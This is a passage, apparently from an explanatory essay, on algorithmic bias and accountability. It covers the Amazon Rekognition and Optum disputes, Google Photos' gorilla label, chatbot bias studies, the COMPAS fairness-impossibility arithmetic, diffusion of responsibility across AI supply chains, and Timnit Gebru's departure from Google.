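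Wood was right about the version. The researchers ran their test in August 2018 and Amazon made significant improvements in November, so the 31% figure described a product the company had since replaced. But Buolamwini asked how many customers had moved to the new version, since some keep using old ones. The update also doesn't show that the earlier finding was wrong, or undo the old version's misclassifications.

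Amazon also offered two tests of its own. In one, the new version guessed the sex of 1,000 men and 1,000 women from each of six ethnic groups, and the company found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. This was the right kind of test, but Wood gave no error rates and didn't say where the pictures came from. He also didn't report separate results for women and men within each group, which is where the audit had found the problem. In the other test, the software compared photographs of politicians with a million other faces and made no false matches at the 99% threshold. This test gave no information about missed matches. It was also a test of facial recognition, so by Wood's own argument it had no bearing on the researchers' result.

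Amazon and the researchers each said they had tried to talk to the other. Wood wrote that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate, while O'Brien reported in *Face recognition researcher fights Amazon over biased AI* (2019) that Buolamwini had emailed Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, the previous summer. In June 2020, after protests against racism across the United States, Amazon announced it would stop police from using its facial recognition for at least a year. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until there was a federal law, and IBM left the market.

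### Optum's mixed answer

Optum handled evidence of bias better than Amazon did. Before the health-care study appeared in October 2019, Optum had reproduced the result and tested a new label with Obermeyer and colleagues. Obermeyer took no pay for this work.

In public, Optum was less accommodating. It thanked the researchers but described as "misleading" both their conclusions and "the use of the model by the health system customer", according to Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. Optum reasoned that hospitals were supposed to combine the cost prediction with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, added that the study had confirmed the model was very good at predicting cost, "which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

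UnitedHealth's statement is true, and the researchers had said the same thing. They objected that predicted cost is a poor way to choose patients for extra care, and predicting cost more accurately would not fix that. The point about doctors is stronger, because patients just below the automatic cut-off did depend on a doctor's decision. But the doctors in the study had barely corrected the program's bias, and patients above the cut-off qualified without a doctor's decision. The hospital shares responsibility for relying on the score as it did, but a company that sells a cost prediction to help hospitals find patients who need care can reasonably expect them to treat it as a measure of need.

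Optum made its public statement while regulators were taking an interest. On 25 October, the day after publication, two New York State officials wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive, calling on the company to show that the program was not discriminatory or stop using it, Government Technology reported. A company in that position has an obvious reason to avoid admitting fault even if it is fixing the problem, so its public statements are a poor guide to whether it is doing so.

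### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 a software developer, Jacky Alciné, found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google immediately apologised, saying it was "appalled and genuinely sorry". It stopped the app from using the label, a block that lasted for years, and said it was working on longer-term fixes. Two former employees later told The New York Times that the training data had contained too few pictures of Black people and that too few staff had tried the feature before its release.

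Journalists have tested the app twice since then. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) described a search through 40,000 pictures. The app found pandas, poodles, baboons and orangutans, but returned nothing for "gorilla", "chimp", "chimpanzee" or "monkey", and Google confirmed that it was blocking those words. Five years later, The New York Times searched 44 pictures and got no results for baboons or orangutans either, so Google had apparently extended the block. Apple's photo app also failed to find most primates. Apple declined to comment, while Google said that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

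There is a serious case for the block. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and worked with the Photos team, supported removing the label, "at least for a while", because few people need to find gorillas and labeling a person as one is a severe insult. She also pointed to the scale of Google Photos, which had 500 million users in 2018. If each had 200 pictures of people, an error rate of one in a billion would still produce 100 such labels. It would also be hard to prove that the rate was that low. Even if a test found no mistakes, it would have to include about three billion pictures for Google to be 95% sure that the true rate was below one in a billion.

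Because of the block, outsiders can't tell whether Google has fixed the underlying fault. A model that confuses people with animals because it was trained on too few dark-skinned faces may fail dark-skinned people in other ways that hiding one label doesn't fix. Google said that it had improved its technology and made its image data more diverse. Google Lens, which searches the web for pictures similar to a user's, provides some indirect evidence that the company's software could recognise gorillas. In 2023, Lens didn't name a gorilla in a picture but did return photographs of other gorillas.

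AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* reported that a Google spokeswoman, answering a later complaint about the company's image labels, acknowledged that a model can be accurate and still pick up, or "even amplify", the biases in its data. The 2018 and 2023 tests no longer cover the whole product, because Google has since added a Gemini-based search feature to Photos. That feature drew so many complaints that Google decided to add a simple switch back to the older search, according to Ars Technica's *After complaints, Google will make it easier to disable gen AI search* (2026).

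### Replies about chatbots

Chatbots can produce so many different answers that blocking a few words does little to prevent biased ones. *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (Kerche and Graham, January 2026) reported that ChatGPT systematically favoured wealthier, Western regions. Within Britain, the chatbot rated Bradford, Middlesbrough and Birmingham as having the "most stupid" people and favoured affluent towns. OpenAI acknowledged concerns about bias and said its latest versions had additional safeguards, according to Eastern Eye's *ChatGPT labels UK's poorer areas as 'most racist' and 'stupid'*.

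This answer is close to Amazon's point about versions, but it is fairer when a chatbot's developer gives it, because developers replace their models so often that a study may well describe an old one by the time it appears. It is also more convenient, because a developer can give it in response to almost any study. It would be more convincing if the developer ran the researchers' questions on the new version and published the results.

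On 23 August 2026, a French comedian who performs as Alicia C'est Tout noticed a racist bias in Google's AI summaries. Two days later, Saliou (2026) reported in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* that the French news site Next had repeated and extended her experiment, and had found racist biases about Algerians and Gitans, a Romani people, in Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots. Giskard, an AI security company, tested 23 models in ten languages and found harmful associations in all of them, according to LeMagIT's *Tous les grands modèles d'IA véhiculent des stéréotypes « préjudiciables » (étude)* (2026). Google drew most of the attention because the comedian happened to be using its product.

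Developers also test their own chatbots and publish some of the results. OpenAI wrote in *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024) that language models "can still sometimes absorb and repeat social biases from training data". The company tested whether ChatGPT answered the same request differently depending on the user's name. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT has much less gender bias than all of us*, answer quality was much the same for every group, and names had very little influence overall, with any effect limited to older models or ones without alignment training.

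That is a useful result about the people who use ChatGPT, but it doesn't cover people whom someone else asks ChatGPT to judge, such as job applicants. A test with names would also miss the kind of bias that Hofmann and colleagues found when only dialect revealed a writer's group. OpenAI had language models help analyse the conversations so that it could study real use while protecting users' privacy, but such models may overlook the same stereotypes as the chatbot they are checking.

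A company's announcement about "bias" may concern political bias rather than discrimination. OpenAI, for example, claimed to have reduced political bias in GPT-5 by 30%. The test included questions about immigration and gender roles, but Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* lists measures such as whether the model dismissed or amplified the user's opinion. A model could do well on these measures and still rank two equally qualified applicants differently because of their race.

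System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, require the same care. A single score on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about stereotypes, can reflect the habitual caution that Ramineni and colleagues found. An employer or hospital can learn much more from a card that separates the ambiguous questions from those whose answer is in the text and gives results for each group, but it would still have to test the model with its own prompts.

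## The COMPAS dispute over what counts as fair

In 2016 journalists accused COMPAS, a risk score that the American company Northpointe sells to courts and jails, of bias against Black defendants. Northpointe replied with correct statistics, which was a better answer to such a charge than Amazon's partly sound, partly evasive objections to its audit. The journalists' main figures were also correct. Researchers soon proved that, outside some unusual cases, no score could have satisfied both sides.

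### The score and its uses

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) gives each person several scores from 1 to 10. The dispute was about the reoffending score, which Northpointe designed to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. In Broward County, Florida, where the dispute began, officials used the score mainly to decide whether to detain people before trial. Other places use it in sentencing, probation or parole.

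The score draws on a 137-item questionnaire. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018), issued under the company's new name, states that most of the items identify what help a person needs and don't affect the risk score. The company has published which variables enter each score but not their weights, according to *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft report on a New Mexico jail that still uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house inmates. Outsiders therefore have to judge the score mainly by comparing it with what people went on to do.

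### ProPublica's figures and Northpointe's reply

The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016) reported that the score was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate but in very different ways. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016), also by ProPublica, calculated the error rates from 7,214 people assessed before trial. It treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending, and a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

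| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Had a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.85% | 23.45% |
| False negative rate | 27.99% | 47.72% |
| Share of those labelled higher risk who had a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have been labeled low risk.

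Northpointe defended COMPAS with the comparison in the last row, where a higher-risk label meant roughly the same chance of a new arrest for both groups. This property is called predictive parity. In *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016) found that the scores were calibrated and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias. ProPublica answered that things look very different to defendants, "particularly those wrongly classified as future criminals".

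Critics also objected that ProPublica's cutoff for "higher risk" was too low, but the gap persisted when Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used the same data and counted only scores above 7 as high risk. Longer criminal records did not fully explain the gap either. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after she accounted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

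*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found one real mistake in ProPublica's analysis. The reporters required two full years of records for people with no new arrest but not for people who were arrested again, so reoffenders were over-represented. Correcting this lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%. The correction barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, but it changes the figures in the last row of the table, so the mistake matters more for Northpointe's measure than for ProPublica's.

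### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that four quantities in any group are tied together:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates.

The formula comes from counting correct and wrong flags. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN(1−FNR) of them. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the number of correct flags by this ratio gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p)N people who don't reoffend gives the false positive rate.

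Predictive parity means that positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people labeled high risk who reoffend, is the same in both groups. Suppose PPV is 0.6 in both groups, and the score also misses 40% of reoffenders in each group.

| Per 100 people | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 30 |
| Correctly flagged (60% of them) | 30 | 18 |
| Wrongly flagged (two for every three correct flags) | 20 | 12 |
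| Don't reoffend | 50 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 20/50 = 40% | 12/70 = about 17% |

This can happen even if nobody treats the groups differently. The group with the higher base rate has more correct flags, so at the same PPV it also has more wrong flags, and these are spread over fewer people who do not reoffend.

By the same formula, the difference in base rates accounts for about three-quarters of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. If COMPAS had had its overall PPV (61%) and false negative rate (37%) in both groups, base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants would have produced false positive rates of about 42% and 26%, a gap of 16 percentage points. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points, which was wider mainly because the score missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white ones.

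At about the same time, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. Suppose that people who reoffend have the same average score, x, in both groups, and people who don't have the same average score, y. If the scores are calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate:

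p = px + (1−p)y, so p(1−x) = (1−p)y

With imperfect prediction, p/(1−p) must equal y/(1−x), which is the same number for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. With perfect prediction, x is 1 and y is 0, and the equation holds for any base rate. Even approximate fairness requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof applies to any way of estimating risk, so a judge working without software faces the same conflict.

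### Choosing between the errors

A developer who accepts this result still has to decide which measure will differ between the groups. Chouldechova calculated that if COMPAS kept the same PPV for both groups and lowered the false positive rate for Black defendants to that of white defendants, it would miss around 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thought it might be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ. Even a small difference in PPV greatly widens the choice of error rates. Setting a separate cut-off for each group is one way to create that difference, but it raises the same legal objections as separate cut-offs in other settings.

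Which error is worse depends on what happens to people with high scores. If a court jailed everyone labelled higher risk for 12 months and released everyone else, then at Broward County's false positive rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of 2.6 months longer in jail than white defendants who would not have reoffended. If a high score led to a place on a support programme instead, people wrongly labelled low risk would have the most to complain about.

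Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. This ratio affects who goes to jail because it sets the level of risk at which flagging someone is justified. If a miss is k times as bad as a wrong flag, flagging does less expected harm than not flagging for anyone whose chance of reoffending is above 1/(1+k), which is 28% when k is 2.6 and 6% when k is 15. In ProPublica's data, 35% of the Black defendants and 29% of the white defendants with low scores had a new arrest. Barenstein's correction would reduce both figures, but a court that applied even the lowest estimate might have to flag many people whom COMPAS labels low risk.

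Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend a definition of fairness, so in practice developers have often chosen one. Eaglin (2017), in *Constructing Recidivism Risk*, argues that developers make judgments about accuracy, equality and the purpose of punishment without any law to guide them, although their interests differ from the public's. Sabera, in *Beyond "Fairness"*, argues that punishing people on the basis of predictions violates their right to be treated as individuals, however the error rates are balanced.

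### Rearrest as a label for reoffending

Both sides measured reoffending by new arrests, but many offences never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably had. If police catch one group more often than another, a score can pass Northpointe's test and still be unfair.

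Suppose that 40 out of every 100 people reoffend in each of two groups, but police arrest 30 of those 40 in group A and 20 in group B. A score that is perfectly calibrated for rearrest will give group A an average risk of 30% and group B an average of 20%, although the groups are equally likely to reoffend. The two kinds of fairness are incompatible here because the groups' rearrest rates differ. Their reoffending rates are the same, so the theorem does not rule out satisfying both kinds of fairness when the score is measured against actual offences.

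Nobody knows how far this describes Broward County, because there is no full record of who reoffended. The best evidence of unequal arrests concerns drugs. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2025) cites survey estimates that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of drug arrests. It suggests leaving such heavily skewed arrests out of the data. Patrols that follow past records can add to the imbalance. This evidence doesn't show how much of the difference between 51% and 39% comes from policing, and ProPublica's error rates are as vulnerable to unequal arrests as Northpointe's reply.

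### Whether fairness costs public safety

Other researchers have argued that making a score fairer means releasing more people who will commit crimes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply that the increase in crime has been overstated because it is measured by arrests. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, a forecast of arrests exaggerates their risk of offending. Lowering their scores would then make the forecast worse at predicting arrests but possibly better at predicting crimes.

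The reasoning is sound if the adjustment corrects no more than the bias in the arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai state this condition and accept that an adjustment could overshoot. Without a reliable measure of the bias, it is hard to tell whether a particular adjustment overshoots.

The adjustment in their own experiment seems to go much too far. The COMPAS formula is secret, so they trained a simple model on Broward County's scores and then adjusted it to label similar shares of Black people and others low risk. The adjusted model did this by labelling almost everyone low risk: 607 of 621 Black people and 614 of 623 others. Of the 441 people in the test who had a new arrest, it labelled 421 low risk, compared with 231 for the unadjusted model. For the change to do no harm, the arrests of those additional 190 people would have to be almost worthless as evidence of crime. Forty-seven of the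 190 were not Black, so bias against Black people can't explain their arrests. A milder adjustment, meant to equalise error rates, raised the number of people with a new arrest who were labelled low risk from 151 to 261.

The article also estimates that being Black raises a person's score by 12% to 19%, all else equal, including criminal history. But its list of variables includes no measure of earlier offences, so part of that effect may come from people's records. The argument about arrests doesn't depend on this estimate. It remains a good reason to distrust calculations of how much is lost by requiring fairness if they treat an arrest as proof of a crime, though it doesn't establish that nothing is lost.

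### How much the arithmetic excuses

Northpointe could fairly say that a gap in false positive rates did not prove it had built the score badly. When base rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, any developer who keeps predictive parity will get unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both.

That defence doesn't justify the size of the gap. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) restates the conflict as a "total unfairness budget" that grows with a score's inaccuracy, so a more accurate score leaves less unfairness to distribute. COMPAS had room to improve. In ProPublica's analysis, it correctly ranked pairs of defendants in which only one reoffended 63.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Northpointe's own study reported 68%, below the 70% it described as the usual threshold for satisfactory accuracy. Reoffending may be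 too unpredictable for anyone to do much better, but a developer has to try to improve its score before claiming that.

Base rates can also change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) proves that predictive parity and equal error rates can coexist when people change their behaviour in response to how a system classifies them. Whether defendants respond to a risk score in this way is an empirical question.

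A score can pass one fairness test and still be unfair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) argues that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness, and COMPAS is a simple example. Northpointe defended the score by arguing that it meant the same for Black and white defendants, but in Broward County it did not mean the same for women and men. Within two years, 47.5% of the women rated high risk had reoffended, compared with 61.2% of the men. A judge who read the scores the same way for both would have overestimated the danger from women. No theorem prevented a fix, because Northpointe already offered a separate version of the test for women, which Broward County didn't use.

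## Why responsibility is passed on within and between organisations

In disputes over biased software, organisations often blame each other, because several contribute to each decision and each can name something that another should have done. Broward County, for example, could reasonably blame Northpointe for a score that overstated women's risk, and Northpointe could reasonably blame the county for not using the version for women.

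### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were making it harder to hold anyone to account for harm. One reason was the problem of many hands: when many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to tell who is to blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, returns to the subject. In most companies, no one person makes all the decisions about a program. Different teams write different parts of it, and it relies on other companies' programs and on hardware. A failure can come from any of these, or from the way two of them interact.

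A classic case, though not one involving bias, is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and weak follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Perhaps none of these would have been fatal without the others. But many of the people involved could have acted differently, so the difficulty of finding a single culprit doesn't make them all innocent.

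Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system. One group chooses the data and the task, another chooses the type of model, and a third trains many versions and keeps the one with the best average accuracy. Many developers also start from a pretrained model that many people at another company built. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing a harm through these stages a solvable technical problem.

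Nissenbaum's other barriers to accountability are that people treat "bugs" as inevitable, that they blame the computer, and that the industry claims ownership of software while denying liability for it. Machine learning makes the first two more tempting, because every useful model makes some mistakes. If a developer promises 94% accuracy and the model achieves it, the developer can dismiss each error as one of the expected 6%. The accuracy figure doesn't show who suffers the errors, and most of them could fall on one small group.

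Cooper and colleagues say Northpointe used mathematics as a scapegoat by blaming the conflict between definitions of fairness. Their criticism is only partly justified because the conflict is real, but Northpointe did choose which definition to satisfy.

### One rejected application

Suppose a woman from Lagos applies for a job in London. The employer's software scores applicants' written answers from 1 to 5 and rejects anyone below 3.5. She scores 3.3 because the model deducts about 0.6 points for phrases that are ordinary in Nigerian English but look like mistakes to many British readers. The same answers in British English would have scored about 3.9 and earned her an interview.

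Several parties contributed to the deduction. A data collector bought old job applications, few of them written by Nigerians, from British firms. Annotators rated the answers for "clear communication" and marked down phrases they didn't recognise. A developer trained a model on the ratings and checked its average accuracy. A software vendor built the model into a recruitment package. The employer bought it and set the cut-off.

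| | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| Data collector | Where the applications came from | Whose applications to include, and what to record about them |
| Annotators | The answers and the instructions, but perhaps not the purpose | Their own ratings, within the instructions |
| Developer | The instructions, the ratings and the model's average accuracy | The label, the instructions, the tests and the model |
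| Vendor | The developer's published results and its customers' uses | Which model to buy, the suggested cut-off and the advice to employers |
| Employer | The job, the applicants and their scores | The cut-off, the human checks and whether to use the software |

She would have passed if the annotators' instructions had told them to ignore dialect, if the developer had halved the deduction, or if the employer had set the cut-off at 3.2. All three are therefore causes in the sense that Porter and colleagues use. One party's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. The developer and the employer could each have prevented this rejection alone, and neither is excused because the other could have done so.

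However, they did not all have the same chance to notice the problem. The employer saw a score of 3.3 with no sign of a deduction. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may be unaware of risks from its suppliers. The suppliers may keep what they know confidential, they may not realise they have created a risk, or the risk may arise only when someone combines their products. Here, the 0.6 deduction causes no rejections until an employer sets a cut-off that good applicants would otherwise only just clear.

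The applicant, who deals only with the employer, knows the least. Someone in her position may not know how the computer reached its decision or whom to petition about it, according to a post on the American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2023).

### What practitioners told interviewers

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI to find out how engineers see their part in such a chain. They came from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects across four continents, and all but one were men. The interviewees generally agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought that preventing it was somebody else's job.

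One engineer built demonstrations of machine translation from free components. He said his team wasn't fully responsible for the components, because others had made them. He did not expect anyone to check his output for bias, because people cared about speed and accuracy, and he believed that "final responsibility" lay with the client who deployed the service. Another interviewee compared himself to someone who makes pipe-making equipment, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels.

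Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity makes large programs manageable and may make faults easier to repair. But a bias in one part can affect everything built on it, and an engineer who knows only one part can't see this happen. The interviewees believed that people have more control over harm the closer they work to the software's final use. Yet a technical lead who worked close to customers, at a company making virtual reality software for the defence industry, was relieved that programme managers dealt with the customers for him.

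*Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) had already found that even developers committed to preventing harm left the main responsibility to users.

Smaller organisations often count on a person to catch the model's mistakes. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, 12 of them at start-ups and the rest at listed companies, a small firm, a city government and an investment firm. Eleven were seriously concerned about accidentally releasing a biased model. Five said biased models could still be safe because a person could override the model or stop using it, and two of them thought users needed no extra tools to do so.

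One of the two was an executive at a health-care diagnostics start-up, who called the model's blind spots "low risk" because a mistake might mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60. Hopkins and Booth remark that the patient might disagree. Only one interviewee, at a pet care company, raised the concern that software could undermine experts' judgment. That company was working with designers to show users how uncertain the model was.

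In Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment, people largely followed biased recommendations, which suggests that the concern was justified. Relying on a human check also shifts blame to the person doing the checking. Cooper and colleagues call this "the human user as scapegoat" and give the example of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. A recruiter who approves a hundred scores a day may be blamed for a bias that she had little chance of noticing.

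The labels and records at the start of the chain get less attention than the model. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews by Google researchers with 53 practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, in areas such as health, farming and credit. Of those interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which a fault in the data causes a series of problems later on, and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project.

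Many of these cascades had nothing to do with discrimination. In one, specks of dust on images caused a model that detects eye disease to fail. But the reasons people neglect data apply to biased data too. Work on models leads to publications and jobs, while work on data is slow and hard to get credit for. One interviewee used insurers' past decisions on claims as labels and estimated that 10% to 15% were wrong, but had no way to correct them. An engineer who built a writing tool for students hadn't considered how it would affect those from poorer families or who wrote English differently.

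The people who collect data often have little reason to do it carefully. A start-up founder in India described a community health worker who earned 3,000 rupees a month however well she did the data work, and had lost the motivation to do it. About a fifth of the interviewees had seen a cascade that began with poor documentation between organisations, which left the receiving organisation to guess what the data meant.

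These three interview studies all predate ChatGPT, and their samples are too small and too dependent on personal contacts to show how common each attitude is. Later work describes the same problem in newer supply chains. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes it hard to find where a failure occurred or who could fix it. *No One to Blame* (2026) identifies nine conditions that prevent accountability, including when responsibility is spread across suppliers and when blame is shifted to the AI system or its users. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) still draws on Widder and Nafus's interviews to explain how responsibility becomes diffuse. It would be worth interviewing engineers at today's chatbot companies about how they see their duties.

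### Deadlines, ethics staff and costs to outsiders

Developers who accept a responsibility may have no time to act on it. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees said that his working week included no hours for responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to worry about it. Another, whose company was already losing customers, feared that discussing ethics with every customer would drive more business away. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that deadlines and thin margins made it harder to improve data, and that clients expected "magic". Some responded by artificially boosting a model's performance for demonstrations.

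Start-ups also have to satisfy investors, often by reporting an accuracy figure, and Hopkins and Booth warn that this can make more diverse data a lower priority. Some start-ups have a better reason to delay adding such data. One, which had mostly dog videos, found that its model could get unpredictably worse each time it added data and retrained. Large companies can train several versions and keep the best, but the start-up couldn't afford to, so it added new kinds of data only when users' needs forced it to. A small company with data about people would face the same problem, with more serious consequences.

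Bias also tends to cost outsiders more than it costs the company. Suppose the vendor in the Lagos example could find and fix the dialect problem for $200,000. The problem costs rejected applicants $1 million in lost wages, but the vendor expects to lose only $50,000 from complaints and cancelled orders. Fixing it would save applicants five times the price of the repair but leave the vendor $150,000 worse off, so the bias could remain even if nobody at the vendor were prejudiced.

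Bad publicity can make a company lose money over harms that would otherwise affect only other people. One interviewee told Widder and Nafus that his employer had cancelled a contract after news reports about a customer's unethical use of its software, and that the threat to profit is "what makes company owners stand up and do something different". Others saw responsible AI as a selling point. But publicity works best for harms that people have already heard of. The interviewees recognised narrow kinds of bias partly because of cases like *Gender Shades*. One military AI researcher worried more about measurable bias in weapons software than about whom his customers would aim the weapons at.

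Cooper and colleagues see fairness research as evidence that the barriers can weaken. Many computer scientists set out to reduce unfair results when they could have dismissed them as an unavoidable property of machine learning.

Companies often give the problem to specialists who can't enforce their advice. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova and colleagues, 2020) describes engineers who see their duty as making a safe, high-quality product, and managers who see theirs as producing revenue. Each may expect someone else to deal with wider social effects, and the ethicists brought in to do so may be outside advisers "without real say". The paper argues that a company consists of competing groups, some sincerely concerned and others thinking of its reputation. *Responsible AI Practices* (Ruster) also lists lack of power to act as one of four common barriers, along with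 organisational culture, modularity and the belief that technology is neutral.

### Timnit Gebru's departure from Google

Gebru, who co-wrote *Gender Shades*, later co-led Google's ethical AI team. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models, which she had written with four Google colleagues and several outside researchers. Google's reviewers had judged the paper unsatisfactory.

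She said Google fired her. Data Center Dynamics reported that she had told the company she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that otherwise she would resign after a suitable period. Google accepted her "resignation" at once and cut off her access to its systems. She also attributed her firing to a message she had sent to an internal list for women and their allies, in which, according to Fortune (2020), she accused the company of paying lip service to diversity.

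Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned. The South China Morning Post's *Top AI ethics researcher says Google fired her over critical e-mail* reports his account that she had threatened to leave unless Google told her which colleagues had judged the draft unpublishable, and that he had refused.

Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions and raised the possibility of leaving. An email from one of her managers, quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*, partly supports each side. The manager accepted Gebru's resignation but wrote that her employment should end "faster than your email reflects" because her message to colleagues was inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager.

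More than 1,200 Google employees signed a letter calling the episode "unprecedented research censorship", according to NDTV (2020), and more than 1,500 academic researchers protested, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for how the company had handled her departure, but Misbar's *Google's Prominent AI Researcher Resigned* (2020) reported that he did not accept that Google had fired her.

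It is unclear from these accounts whether Google objected to the paper's quality or its message. Either way, Google's ethics researchers needed the company's approval to publish criticism of a technology it was developing. The episode also affected how people elsewhere saw their own position. One of Widder and Nafus's interviewees, who misremembered Gebru as a vice-president, took it to mean that a company cares about ethics only until ethics affects its business.

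### The argument that a model only mirrors society

Six months before she left Google, Gebru argued publicly with Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, about where bias comes from. Researchers at Duke University had released PULSE, a model that turns a pixelated face into a realistic one, and someone had shown that it turned Barack Obama into a white man. LeCun wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He explained that the researchers had used a network pretrained mainly on white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African.

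Gebru replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." In a tutorial that month, she had argued that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", according to VentureBeat. LeCun answered that he had never meant data was the only cause, just that it was clearly the cause in this case. He listed the choice of features, the model's architecture, its training objective and the way people deploy it as other causes, but maintained that data was the main one in modern systems. The Gradient reports that the exchange then turned bitter. Many researchers found LeCun's call for a rational and unemotional discussion condescending towards a Black woman who was an expert on the subject, while others thought he was arguing in good faith.

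LeCun's explanation of PULSE is plausible, and neither he nor Gebru denied that data matters. The computer scientist Charles Isbell objected that focusing on data takes responsibility away from the designer, who then has less reason to examine the assumptions in the design. LeCun didn't claim that designers were blameless, but people who want to excuse them can build on his explanation. They can argue that a model only mirrors its data and the data only mirrors society, so society is at fault.

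One weakness of this argument is that models often amplify the imbalances in their data. A deeper problem is that developers choose the data. In LeCun's own example, if faces from Senegal would have changed the results, then whoever chose the faces had some control over the results. Employers also make a choice when they treat a model's output as a reason to reject someone.

Porter and colleagues include foresight and the ability to act differently among their conditions for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists similar conditions, along with some control over the outcome, as common to most accounts of moral responsibility. The mirror argument is stronger on some of these conditions than on others.

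What a developer can foresee depends on what others have already learned. The encyclopedia describes a programmer who released one of the first self-copying programs, or "worms", and was surprised by how fast it spread. Whether he had been negligent was debatable then, but nobody would accept surprise as an excuse now. Amazon's team could perhaps have pleaded inexperience when it trained its models on past applications in 2014, but a developer who did the same in 2026 could not. Some faults are still hard to predict, such as the bias that appeared when Karvonen and Marks included company details in their tests. For these faults, developers have a duty to test widely and act on the results.

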